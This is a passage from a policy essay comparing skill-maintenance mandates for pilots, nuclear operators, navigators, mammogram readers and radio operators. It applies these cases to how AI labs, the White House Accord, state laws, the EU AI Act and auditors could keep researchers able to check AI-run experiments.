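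Almost five years later, the FAA was preparing to ask airlines how they had responded to this advice. The form for the *Survey of Industry's Response to Safety Alert for Operators (SAFO) 17007*, in a file dated January 2022, allows for 324 responses from airlines and charter operators. The questions cover what they changed, how long this took and what data they used to see whether it worked, and operators can answer that they took no action. The survey was voluntary, so operators that had ignored the advice might have been less likely to reply.

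### Advice that airlines did follow

Airlines sometimes follow advice. In 2006 the FAA recommended that they teach pilots how to recover from a bounced landing. According to the FAA, two trade associations polled their members in 2009, and both reported that every member had done so. But the airlines were reporting on themselves, through organizations that represent them. The advice was also easy to follow, because it mostly meant adding the technique to manuals, ground training and briefings.

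In a second example, the FAA began checking in June 2009, four months after the Colgan crash, whether 85 airlines had a system for retraining weak pilots. Some did not, but by January 2010, when the inspections ended, all the airlines had at least part of one, although no rule yet required it. The airlines had just seen a crash and may have expected a rule, so the change can't be credited to the inspections alone.

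In both cases, someone later asked what airlines had done. The FAA could have done the same after its 2013 alert, and the auditors criticized it for not doing so. A regulator that checks whether companies follow its advice may get some of the effect of a mandate much sooner than a mandate would. This works best for something an inspector can look up, such as a page in a manual, because it is harder to check whether a pilot has stayed in practice.

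### Why airlines did not do more by themselves

The auditors don't report any airline telling them that it discouraged hand flying to save money, so explanations of what airlines did are partly inferred from their circumstances.

Crashes of this kind are so rare that an airline seldom sees the consequences of too little practice. The 11 accidents the FAA identified over 22 years amount to one every two years for the whole industry. If 83 airlines shared that risk equally, each could expect one such accident in about 166 years. A manager could therefore discourage hand flying for an entire career without seeing one at their airline.

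The benefits of automation, by contrast, appear on every flight. Autopilots save fuel and fly more precisely, and the FAA was asking for more precision. By the time of the audit, it had introduced over 1,550 flight procedures that depend on automated systems, and airlines required pilots to use the autopilot where aircraft flew closer together at high altitude. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time. The Inspector General's office expected pilots to have even fewer opportunities to fly by hand in the future.

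Hand flying with passengers aboard also carries some risk. An airline that discourages it may avoid small errors now but leave its pilots less prepared for a rare emergency. Practicing in simulators largely removes this tradeoff, but simulators cost money. Researchers at an AI lab face less of a tradeoff, because a mistake in a practice exercise harms nobody.

Pilots may not have pressed for more practice either, if they overestimated their skill as those in Gillen's test seem to have done. One pilot who conducts evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded session, to reduce the chance of a mistake. This is only one person's account, but pilots who are being graded have a clear incentive to do so. A test meant to reveal fading skill can miss it if people are allowed to use automation during the test.

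The lack of measurement probably made this worse. Seven of the nine airlines did not analyze how much their pilots used the autopilot, so they could not have seen hand flying decline. An airline that encouraged practice would have had trouble showing its managers that the money was well spent.

Airlines showed less sign of the race that worries AI labs. In the FAA's summary of the comments, airlines complained about the cost of practice, but not that it would put them behind a rival. At an average of $380,000 a year, it would hardly have done so. Airlines probably saw little to gain from the practice. A mandate helps with that too, because it applies whether or not each company believes the practice works, but the regulator then needs good reasons of its own to believe it.

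### Whether flying became safer

The FAA's $689 million is a forecast, and testing it against crash statistics will take a long time. At the old rate, one would expect five relevant accidents in a decade. Even if the training had no effect, there would be about a one in eight chance of seeing two or fewer in the first decade under the rule.

Other factors make the comparison even harder to interpret. Accidents had already been declining. A separate rule in 2013 raised the qualifications that copilots need, and airlines were adopting new systems for managing safety. Pilots already flying in March 2019 had another year to complete their first round of the new exercises, so many would have finished just before the pandemic sharply reduced air travel.

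Airlines could learn more by comparing pilots' hand-flying scores from before and after the training, or by looking for handling errors in recorded flight data. That would show whether pilots had become better at flying by hand, but not how many crashes any improvement had prevented.

The Inspector General's office doubted that the FAA knew how much practice was enough. It had recommended that the FAA set standards for judging whether pilots get enough opportunity to maintain their manual skills. The FAA agreed, and said the 2013 rule already added manual flying to training. The office replied that the FAA had not explained how it determined this would be enough, and left the recommendation open. The office also cites a 2013 NASA study suggesting that what pilots learn from predictable training exercises may not carry over well to real surprises. Thirty minutes of practice with expected emergencies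 every two years might therefore achieve less than the FAA hoped.

The 2013 rule is weakest on assessing monitoring, the skill that both Colgan pilots failed to use. A 1994 NTSB study found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 airline accidents. The rule requires airlines to give pilots an opportunity to practice monitoring in simulated flights, but not to grade it separately. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors read specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to judge whether a pilot was monitoring well, beyond listening for the remarks that crews must make aloud.

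The auditors asked the FAA to define ways to measure how well pilots monitor, for airlines to use in training and evaluation. They noted that experts had suggested some, such as how reliably a pilot detects a changed autopilot setting or a deviation from the planned path. The FAA agreed to describe a monitoring pilot's duties but declined to base training on such measures. AI labs could get a similar measure by planting errors and recording how often researchers catch them. A regulator would need a measure of this kind to tell whether required practice was working.

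## Nuclear operators, naval navigators and other comparisons

US airlines did little about hand flying until a regulator required it, but one industry is weak evidence about others. Reactor operators, naval officers, doctors who read mammograms and radio operators have all had to learn a skill, in some cases because a regulator required it and in others because an industry body or their employer did. These four cases can show whether a profession ever keeps up a skill without a regulator, but not how often this happens.

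### Reactor operators before and after Three Mile Island

The first US nuclear regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, did not want to license reactor operators. In 1954 its chairman told Congress that plant owners should train and monitor their own operators. Senator John Bricker replied that pulling the wrong lever could matter to the public as well as to the company, and Congress made licensing compulsory. The *Operator Licensing History* of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, describes these events.

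Nuclear operators at first renewed their licenses every two years by showing that they had worked safely, with no new exam. In the late 1960s, about 98% of operators saw or took part in a reactor startup, a shutdown or an abnormal event within two years. The regulator's staff expected these opportunities to become less frequent because new plants were larger and would run much longer without stopping. From September 1973, operators had to complete a retraining program or pass another exam to renew.

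Bainbridge published the same argument about reliable plants ten years later. The regulator expected skills to fade and acted without waiting for an accident.

Its rule did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread the signs for several hours and sharply reduced the emergency cooling, which ruined the reactor. A presidential commission blamed shallow training more than lack of practice, since even senior operators did not understand the plant well enough to handle such a confusing accident. Forrest Remick, who had trained and examined operators, had warned in 1975 that their training relied on rote memory and was aimed at passing exams. A lab that drilled its researchers on the same few planted errors might likewise leave them unprepared for unfamiliar ones.

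The NRC soon raised the pass mark on the written exam for new operators from 70% to 80% and called for more simulator training. In the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, Congress ordered a full rule within twelve months, but it did not come until March 1987. In 1983 the agency's own auditors found that it had given no requalification exams and was approving renewals automatically to avoid a backlog, so it was not enforcing the practice requirements it already had.

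The rule now in force, *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* (1987) of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires each operator to complete a retraining program at least every 24 months, pass a written exam and pass an operating test every year. Operators do 12 of the standard program's 27 exercises annually, including starting up the reactor, controlling the feedwater by hand and dealing with a loss of coolant or electrical power. They can do most of these on a simulator. They must also work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, about 11% of full-time hours. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision before returning to the controls.

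Plant owners write and give the requalification tests, and the NRC inspects each program every other year, according to its *Backgrounder on Reactor Operator Licensing*. From 1987, the NRC required each operator to pass an exam it gave itself during the six-year life of a license. This overstretched the examiners and frightened the operators. One shift supervisor called exam week worse than a year in Vietnam. The NRC dropped the requirement in 1994, having concluded that many failures were the fault of the programs rather than the operators.

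Southern Nuclear (2021), a company that runs reactors, says its operators spend one week in six in the classroom and simulator, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Worker Training* also describes retraining every sixth week. That is about 17% of working time, more than three times the 5% used as an example for AI labs. A lab that did the same would fall about two months further behind an otherwise identical rival each year. Some of the training time goes to lectures and to changes in the plant, so not all of it is unassisted practice. The requalification rule does not set a number of hours.

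Nuclear licensing also happens to reduce the risk that a plant will lose its investment in training to a competitor. An operator's license is valid only at the plant where she trained, and it expires when she leaves the job. Another plant that hires her usually has to train and license her again.

### An industry that inspects itself

The presidential commission wanted strict government standards, but also told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Within a year of the accident, the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with an annual budget of $11 million, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*.

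Experts from INPO and from other power companies review each US reactor about every two years, and chief executives hear the results in person. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut down plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular problems. INPO also gives each plant a score, which affects what the plant pays the industry's collective insurer, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

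In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees judges this self-regulation a surprising success, and his title suggests why companies accepted it. After Three Mile Island, an accident at any plant could turn the public against all the companies. The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill wrote that the oil industry's reputation likewise depends on its "lowest-performing members" (quoted in World Nuclear News, *Nuclear power a leader in safety*). In the years after Three Mile Island, most US power companies also sold electricity only in their own territories, so a company could train its operators for longer without falling behind a rival.

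In the earlier example of two labs, this is the case where the other lab benefits a lot and there is no loss from falling behind. An agreement is well worth having, but each company can still gain by leaving the training to others. Insurance helps because a badly run plant pays more itself. Devanney, a blogger and harsh critic of the NRC, argues that federal law makes the plants insure one another and that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance.

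INPO's work on training is the best evidence here that an industry can act before a regulator forces it to. INPO told the NRC in 1979 that it would accredit training programs, three years before Congress ordered the agency to act. When NRC staff proposed a training rule in February 1984, INPO's retiring president said it would "end the march to excellence", because companies would settle for the legal minimum. The NRC gave the industry two years to show what it could do. By early 1986 INPO had accredited 131 programs and had 610 left to accredit, and its president promised that companies that missed their deadlines would "suffer considerable public embarrassment", according to the NRC's *Training and Qualification*.

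Public Citizen, a campaign group, then sued. In 1990 a federal appeals court ruled in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* that Congress had demanded binding requirements, and wrote that the NRC had encouraged accreditation without making it mandatory. The agency issued a binding rule in 1993 but wrote it so that INPO's accredited programs already complied, which in effect made the industry's own standard compulsory.

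INPO still worked under the threat of government intervention. The two years of grace were conditional, and a senator had introduced a bill to set up a national training academy. INPO also failed for years at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In 1984 it criticized managers there for not enforcing standards, and later inspections found little improvement. On March 31, 1987, the NRC shut the plant's working reactor after discovering that operators routinely slept on duty. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better after the shutdown, when INPO told the company's directors that top management was to blame and they replaced the president and the chairman.

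Critics say INPO's approach, voluntary self-regulation, has failed more broadly. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics Post Fukushima* lists it among the things that failed at both Three Mile Island and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. Three Mile Island happened before INPO existed, and INPO did not oversee Fukushima, so neither accident is much evidence about INPO itself.

### A navy that changed its mind

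Sailors can find their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant and looking up the result in tables. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reports that the US Naval Academy dropped its full course in this method in the late 1990s as outdated. *U.S. Navy Midshipmen Returning to the Sextant* (Laursen, 2015) gives the year as 1998, while the US Navy says the Academy removed the subject in 2006. Some shorter lessons may have continued until then.

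Satellite navigation had made the sextant unnecessary on an ordinary day, but the Navy later worried that an attacker might disable the satellites or a ship's computers. Yachting's *U.S. Navy celestial navigation* repeats a Naval Academy instructor's remark, "The problem is, there's no backup." The Navy resumed celestial navigation training for ship navigators in 2011, and the Academy resumed lessons in 2015 on the orders of the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer, with no outside regulator involved.

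A 1997 military exercise had already documented serious weaknesses in the Defense Department's computer systems, according to Lawfare's *Manual Procedures As Protection Against Cyber Threats*. If Laursen's date is right, the Academy ended its course a year after that exercise and restored it 17 years later.

The Navy was slow to act even though it faced none of the obstacles that might stop an AI lab from providing practice. It suffers the consequences itself if a ship gets lost, its officers can't take their skills to a rival navy, and a few hours of lessons won't make it lose an arms race.

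It did not restore much, either. Students get three hours of "celestial familiarization" in their third year, within a broader navigation course. Ocean Navigator complains that this leaves out the core work of a celestial navigator. The Navy added the subject to its manual of required competencies so that a later instructor could not quietly drop it again. That protects the lesson, but having taken it as a student does not show that an officer can still find her position ten years later.

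The Coast Guard Academy also dropped celestial navigation, from 2005 to 2008, and later restored it, according to a U.S. Naval Institute article. The article describes using a sextant to check electronic instruments as well as to replace them when they fail. An officer whose satellite receiver is giving a false position may have no reason to doubt it until she takes a measurement that doesn't depend on satellites. Checking AI research is more like detecting that false position than coping with an outage.

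### Counting mammograms

Congress passed the Mammography Quality Standards Act in 1992, when many people worried that the quality of breast X-rays varied too much between clinics. It left the details to the Food and Drug Administration. Under federal regulations, a doctor must interpret at least 240 mammograms under supervision within six months to qualify, and then 960 in every 24 months to stay qualified. According to the American College of Radiology, doctors also need 15 credits of continuing education every three years.

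The FDA counted readings partly because it had no better measure. In its 1996 proposal (Federal Register, 1996), the agency said that no national standard or continuing test of competence existed for reading mammograms. A count is at least easy to check. Inspectors visit each clinic every year and review the previous 24 months.

The requirement comes to about nine mammograms a week. If each took four minutes, an invented figure, that would be about 32 hours a year. Somebody has to read these patients' mammograms anyway, so the rule adds almost no work for a specialist. It mainly affects doctors who read only a few mammograms and must either find more or stop.

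But the rule only sets a minimum number of images and does not ban assistance. A doctor could have AI mark suspicious spots on all 960 images and still meet it. The Polish doctors whose detection of adenomas fell were busier than before, so a minimum number of examinations would not have revealed the decline. A lab that required its researchers to review a minimum number of experiments a year would have the same problem unless they did some of those reviews without AI.

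### Retiring Morse code

For most of the 20th century, ships in trouble called for help in Morse code, and large ships had to carry someone who could send it. In 1988 the member states of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN shipping agency, agreed to replace this system with a largely automatic network of satellites and radio. The IMO says the network became fully effective on February 1, 1999.

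Morse distress calls depended heavily on other ships being close enough to hear and respond, whereas the new system alerts rescue centers on shore and works even if nobody has time to send an SOS. Countries phased it in over several years and kept some old precautions at first. Ships went on listening to the voice distress channel for a while after Morse ended, as the insurer Steamship Mutual told its members. Officers had to qualify on the new equipment, so the change replaced one required skill with another.

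Radio officers objected that the change put shipowners' money ahead of lives. The Nautical Institute's *The Demise of the Morse Code* includes their complaint and concedes that some readers will hear only the bitterness of people whose training is no longer wanted. The officers had an obvious interest in the outcome, as would AI researchers who argued that their own judgment is indispensable.

Amateur radio operators had to pass a Morse test for certain licenses until 2007. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) said in an order that it had cut back the test as far as international rules allowed (FCC, 2000). It could not drop the test until 2003, when other countries agreed to make it optional. Its proposal to do so drew more than 3,800 comments, according to ARRL's *FCC noncommittal on "Morse code" proceeding* (2006). The ARRL, which represents amateurs, wanted to keep the test for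 the highest class of license.

*FCC to Drop Morse Code Testing for All* (2006) reports that the FCC called the test an unnecessary burden that might discourage people from advancing. One petitioner argued that amateurs who knew Morse could serve as a strategic reserve in an emergency. The FCC refused to reconsider. According to Radio World, the FCC's view was that people handling emergencies now used voice, data and video, which are much faster. The petitioner's argument was also weak because applicants passed the test only once, at five words a minute, which did little to ensure that they could still use Morse in a disaster 20 years later.

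### When dropping a skill was right

The Navy gave up celestial navigation, and shipping regulators gave up Morse code, because machines did those jobs better on an ordinary day. The Navy came to regret its decision, while the case for ending Morse at sea still looks sound. The difference is that the maritime network gave ships several separate ways to call for help, and crews could tell whether these worked without using Morse. After the switch to satellite navigation, the Navy had only one source of position and no independent way to check it.

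By that standard, a lab can probably let its researchers forget how to write routine code if automated tests catch the bugs and another model can take over during an outage. It should be slower to let them lose the ability to recognize a bad experiment while it has no other reliable way to find one.

The NRC has had to decide how much skill people need when a machine can work without them. In March 2026 it finalized new rules for advanced reactors, as reported in Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Some of these plants will be able to meet safety requirements without relying on anyone to respond to an accident, and the law firm Perkins Coie explains that they will not need individually licensed operators.

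Even there, the NRC kept a practice requirement. The section on *Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* requires operators to handle the controls of the plant or a simulator and to pass periodic exams, and anyone who fails must stop work until they have retrained and passed. But as the automation improved, the agency relaxed the mandate, and each plant now proposes its own interval between exams, which the NRC has to approve.

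### Whether professions needed a regulator

Professions sometimes practice without a regulator making them. The Navy restored a navigation skill on its own, and the nuclear industry built most of a training system before any binding rule required it. Both had unusual reasons to act. The Navy itself would bear the loss if its navigators lacked the skill, and the power companies had just seen one accident threaten their whole business. Even so, the Navy settled for three hours of training, and the Peach Bottom nuclear plant changed only after the government shut it down.

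Employers seem to act on their own when they would bear much of the harm, but they tend to act late or do too little, and a regulator is most useful for dealing with the worst performers. The mammography case is weak evidence either way, because the law came before anyone could see whether clinics would have set a minimum themselves.

When a skill goes out of date, a mandate that requires it can take years to remove. Amateur radio operators still had to pass a Morse test for about seven years after the FCC had cut it back as far as international rules allowed. Those rules prevented the FCC from dropping the test for about half that time, and the FCC took the other half to change its own rule. For a skill that AI may overtake in one year, a mandate that took that long to remove would be worse than no mandate.

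### What made the mandates workable

Rules for reactor operators and mammogram readers relied on conditions that the airline rule shared to a large extent. AI research mostly lacks them.

| Condition | Reactor operators | Mammogram readers | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can bar an unqualified person | Yes, through a license | Yes, through FDA qualifications | No license exists |
| The task changes slowly | Yes | Fairly slowly | No |
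| Someone can test the skill | Yes, on a simulator | Not in 1996, so the FDA counted readings | Perhaps, with planted errors |
| Failures come to light | Usually | Often, when a cancer appears later | Often not |

The lack of a license for AI researchers may be the least important difference between them and nuclear operators. INPO accredits training programs instead of people, and the NRC stopped examining every operator itself because weak programs caused many of the exam failures. A rule for AI labs could similarly cover how a lab trains and tests the people who approve its research.

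The pace of change is harder to deal with. The NRC took eight years to write its rule after Three Mile Island, while AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled about every three months. Any official list of 27 exercises for AI researchers would be out of date before it took effect. Nuclear rules offer one way around this. A plant can replace the list with a program based on its own analysis of the job, which it must revise as it sees how trained people perform. The regulator then checks the method and leaves the exercises to the employer. But an employer that thinks practice is useless could write a very easy program. Someone would therefore have to judge the programs, and most of the people who know enough to do that work at the labs.

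Testing requires a known right answer. In a simulator, the instructor knows which valve has failed. Planted errors give AI research something similar, but nobody has shown that researchers who find them are also better at finding real errors. Until someone does, a regulator would have to count hours or reviews instead, as the FDA did with mammograms, and accept that people could meet the requirement without learning much.

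Visible accidents help to get a rule passed, but an AI lab's mistaken conclusion about a model may never cause an accident that anyone can trace to a lost skill. The nuclear rule of 1973 did not need an accident, however. The regulator's staff knew how many operators had taken part in a start-up or shutdown in the previous two years, and could see why that number would fall. An AI lab could similarly count how many of the people who approve its experiments have run one without AI in the past two years.

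## Who could require practice at AI labs

A lab could do that count in an afternoon. An outsider would need a law, a contract or enough influence to make the lab hand over the number. Most outsiders also see a model only when it goes on sale, long after researchers have approved the experiments behind it. Anyone who gets access to the lab would still have to check whether the practice in its records actually took place.

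### A lab's own safety policy

A lab's leaders could start unassisted practice immediately by turning off the AI tools for an afternoon, and could drop it a week later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described several safety measures the company had taken voluntarily. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essay, that Amodei calls them experiments rather than permanent commitments.

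One of them suggests that competition leaves a lab room for practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic pushed back pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. Amodei called this "very substantial" given that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Practice for 5% of working hours sets a lab back by at most 18 days a year, so six weeks equals more than two years of practice. The delay probably set Anthropic back by less than six weeks, since its other research continued. Even so, a lab that accepted such a delay on its own can hardly argue that competition rules out two hours of practice a week.

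In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Anthropic also recently moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. These moves could supply reviewers who have run experiments recently. But if those reviewers ran their experiments mostly through AI agents, they may have the same gaps as the colleagues they join.

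A lab can promise practice in a policy without its researchers doing any. For example, it could write that "qualified researchers" review every major experiment and then treat everyone on its staff as qualified. That would be harder if the policy specified a test, a date and the minimum score a researcher needs to approve experiments.

### An agreement between labs

If a lab skips practice only because its rivals would gain an advantage, an agreement between the labs could solve the problem. But US antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade together, and an agreement to produce less is among the riskiest kinds. It may be illegal even if the motive is good. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the society's argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

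A pact to turn off AI every Friday would directly reduce each lab's output, so it might look like an agreement to slow down. A shared test for the people who approve experiments would be easier to defend, because each lab could still choose how to prepare its staff and when to release models. Labs could also ask the Justice Department beforehand whether it would object.

Labs cannot legally protect their investment in training by agreeing not to recruit each other's trained staff. In 2010 the Justice Department made Google, Apple and four other companies end agreements of that kind.

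The labs already have a place to discuss a common test. In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). A president's encouragement does not by itself exempt them from antitrust law, so they would still need to be careful about what they discuss. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations was effective because a regulator could shut a plant and an insurer charged badly run plants more. The labs would have neither, so the least willing member could refuse to agree to any test that some labs would fail.

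### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence includes the same promise. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it on September 29. *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

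Mascellino lists four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and after release. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it too, and an independent board committee should receive reports from all of them. The first layer covers training, so it applies to more of a lab's internal work than most product rules do.

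None of the four layers, as Mascellino describes them, concerns the skills of the people doing the checking. The internal team is the obvious place to add a skill requirement. Members who can't spot a bad experiment can confirm that a monitoring system is running, but not that its results are meaningful.

In December the companies agreed on dates, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each should form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

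A lab could meet every one of these dates without changing much. It could rename an existing team and sign a contract with an auditor, since the audit itself has no deadline. The companies are also due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. If a lab wanted its auditor to examine reviewers' skills, January's standards would be a good place to say so, but this would be voluntary.

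The administration has sent mixed signals about what happens to a company that falls short. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves, according to Mascellino. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Two weeks later, the White House task force on AI told labs to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Government pressure can work without a law, as it did when federal inspectors checked how airlines retrained weak pilots. The task force could similarly ask each lab how it knows its reviewers are competent.

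### What Amodei wants Congress to require

In his essay, Amodei proposes a federal law based on five principles that would apply to companies at or near the frontier of AI. Parekh gives the fullest account of these principles.

| Principle | What the law would require | Where staff skill could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a lab starts training a frontier model or using it internally | The assessment could report how well its reviewers do without AI |
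| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed third parties, who could block a release or internal training | Testers could examine the reviewers as well as the model |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the lab with access like an employee's | Evaluators could plant errors and see who finds them |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much stronger model helps improve the next one | Reviewers could have to pass a test before the wait ends |
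| Pacing | Thresholds that block models whose safety has not kept up with their capability | Human ability to check the model could count as part of safety |

The last column lists possible additions that are not part of Amodei's plan as Parekh describes it. The proposals would still do more for practice than any rule aimed at finished products, because they give someone the right to be inside the lab during research.

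Embedded evaluators look the most promising. They would work somewhat like bank supervisors, who have desks in the banks they oversee. An evaluator who attends the meetings where researchers approve experiments can notice that nobody has asked how many methods an agent tried, an omission that would never appear in a written report. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. A lab could make them ineffective by inviting them to the wrong meetings, and evaluators who work with the same people for years may become reluctant to criticize them.

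The waiting period has drawn the most attention. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) presents the shorter period as a sign of the commercial pressure on labs. During the 14 days, Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, though its safety and security staff may use it.

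Researchers can keep using the previous model during a wait, so a wait does not by itself make them practice unassisted. But practicing during the wait would lose somewhat less output than practicing after it. Suppose the old model multiplies a researcher's output by four and the new one by five. An hour of real work without AI would then lose three hours' worth of unassisted output during the wait, and four afterwards. A lab that trained two frontier models a year would have 160 working hours in its two 14-day waits, more than the 104 working hours in 5% of a year. It is unknown whether two concentrated bursts of practice preserve skill as well as a little practice every week.

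Some critics distrust the source of these proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay on the subject, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes harm more likely but asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown could protect whichever company is ahead. Requiring practice would protect it much less, since a rule on working hours takes the same share of time from every lab, including the leader. But labs could make the tests easy if they designed them, which is a good reason to have somebody else do it.

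Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also asks Congress to pass three bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The bills are part of his argument about restraining China, so they would not govern how an American lab trains its staff. A dispute in Congress over state AI laws matters more for unassisted practice. Some members want any federal law to override state laws, while Amodei wants it to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on this for rules about frontier models.

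### California and New York

State law could make a lab's own promises legally binding. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main requirements to companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The framework must cover risks from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

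SB 53 lets companies choose most of the measures in their frameworks. A lab that promised to test its reviewers twice a year could break the law by skipping a test, while a competitor that promised only "appropriate human review" would have few specific commitments to violate. Labs therefore have some reason to make vague promises. A company can also drop even a firm promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

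New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, takes a similar approach. It gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Incident reports would do little to reveal fading skills, because labs can't report errors they haven't noticed. An office with its own staff could do more if it asked labs how they test the people who approve their research.

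If Congress overrode these laws without putting anything similar in their place, labs' published promises would lose this legal force.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closest to the idea that overseers must be competent. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. Article 26 adds that an organization using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

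These articles mostly don't apply to AI research. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, exams and policing, but not a lab's use of AI to run its own experiments. The Act also exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, and systems that exist solely for scientific research. The EU has been revising the timetable for its high-risk rules, but a different starting date would not make them cover lab research.

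Even where Article 26 applies, "competence" does not have to mean competence without AI. An employer could show a certificate from a two-hour course on the system as evidence of competence. Doctors who passed such a course might still find fewer growths when the AI is off.

The Act has separate duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate their models and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. Under the code, teams evaluating a model should combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question, and credentials such as a doctorate or relevant work experience count as evidence. This is a sensible way to keep out people who never had the skill, but it doesn't identify people who have lost it. The European Commission could change this fairly easily, without asking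 lawmakers to amend the Act, by asking for recent evidence such as a test result from the past year.

EU rules also apply to American labs that sell their models in Europe. An EU practice requirement could therefore affect research in San Francisco, though a lab might delay its European release instead.

### Auditors and evaluators

Several of these routes depend on an outsider who can judge how skilled a lab's staff are. In the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI audits, argues that the Accord doesn't define auditors' qualifications or independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter standards, but the gap she describes is real.

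Desai is also concerned about audits with a narrow scope. A company can hire an evaluator to examine a few controls, get a favorable report and let customers assume that it covers everything. A narrow audit of unassisted practice might confirm that the lab has a written program and that 95% of researchers attended. A broader audit would give a random sample of reviewers some flawed experiments and report how many flaws the reviewers found, but both audits could conclude that the lab has "effective human oversight".

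She also thinks no single profession has all the necessary skills. Technical evaluators understand how models behave, while professional auditors know how to examine records and controls. Auditors could check attendance, but evaluators would have to write the test. Auditors who let AI do most of their work may need practice too, though hardly anyone discusses this.

Audits can keep up with fast-changing technology, as one existing service shows. Desai describes the service, offered jointly by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines an ordinary examination of controls with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. Quarterly tests of a lab's reviewers would be more frequent than any of those for pilots or nuclear operators.

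### Insurers, investors, buyers and staff

Others have no power to inspect a lab but can offer it money, customers or talent. The table lists one thing each might do and one way a lab could satisfy them with little effort.

| Who | What they could do | How a lab could comply on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Charge less if reviewers pass a test | Test only its best reviewers |
| Investors | Ask the board to report test results | Report hours of training instead |
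| Government buyers | Make testing a condition of a contract | Test only the team that handles the contract |
| Research funders | Attach a testing condition to joint projects | Pay for the work itself |
| Employees | Choose labs that set aside time for practice | Advertise practice time that deadlines always cancel |

Insurers will care about reviewers' skills only if the lab could be liable for harm the reviewers fail to prevent. Amodei argues that AI companies should stay liable when they don't take reasonable care, even if they obey an AI law, and Mowshowitz quotes and supports this argument. Courts sometimes decide that reasonable care includes a precaution most of an industry has not adopted. In 1932 a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, though few tugs had them at the time.

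A court could apply the same reasoning to a lab whose reviewers had not run an experiment for years. That case would be harder to win, because nobody has shown that practice helps researchers catch errors, whereas it was obvious how a forecast would have kept the tugs in port. Research funders could help most by paying for a study to test this, since a clear result would also give insurers a basis for setting prices.

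Investors may not always punish a lab for a modest delay, though they are usually blamed for pushing labs to hurry. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, after falling below their initial price the week before. One morning's trading is very weak evidence, and the shares may have risen for other reasons.

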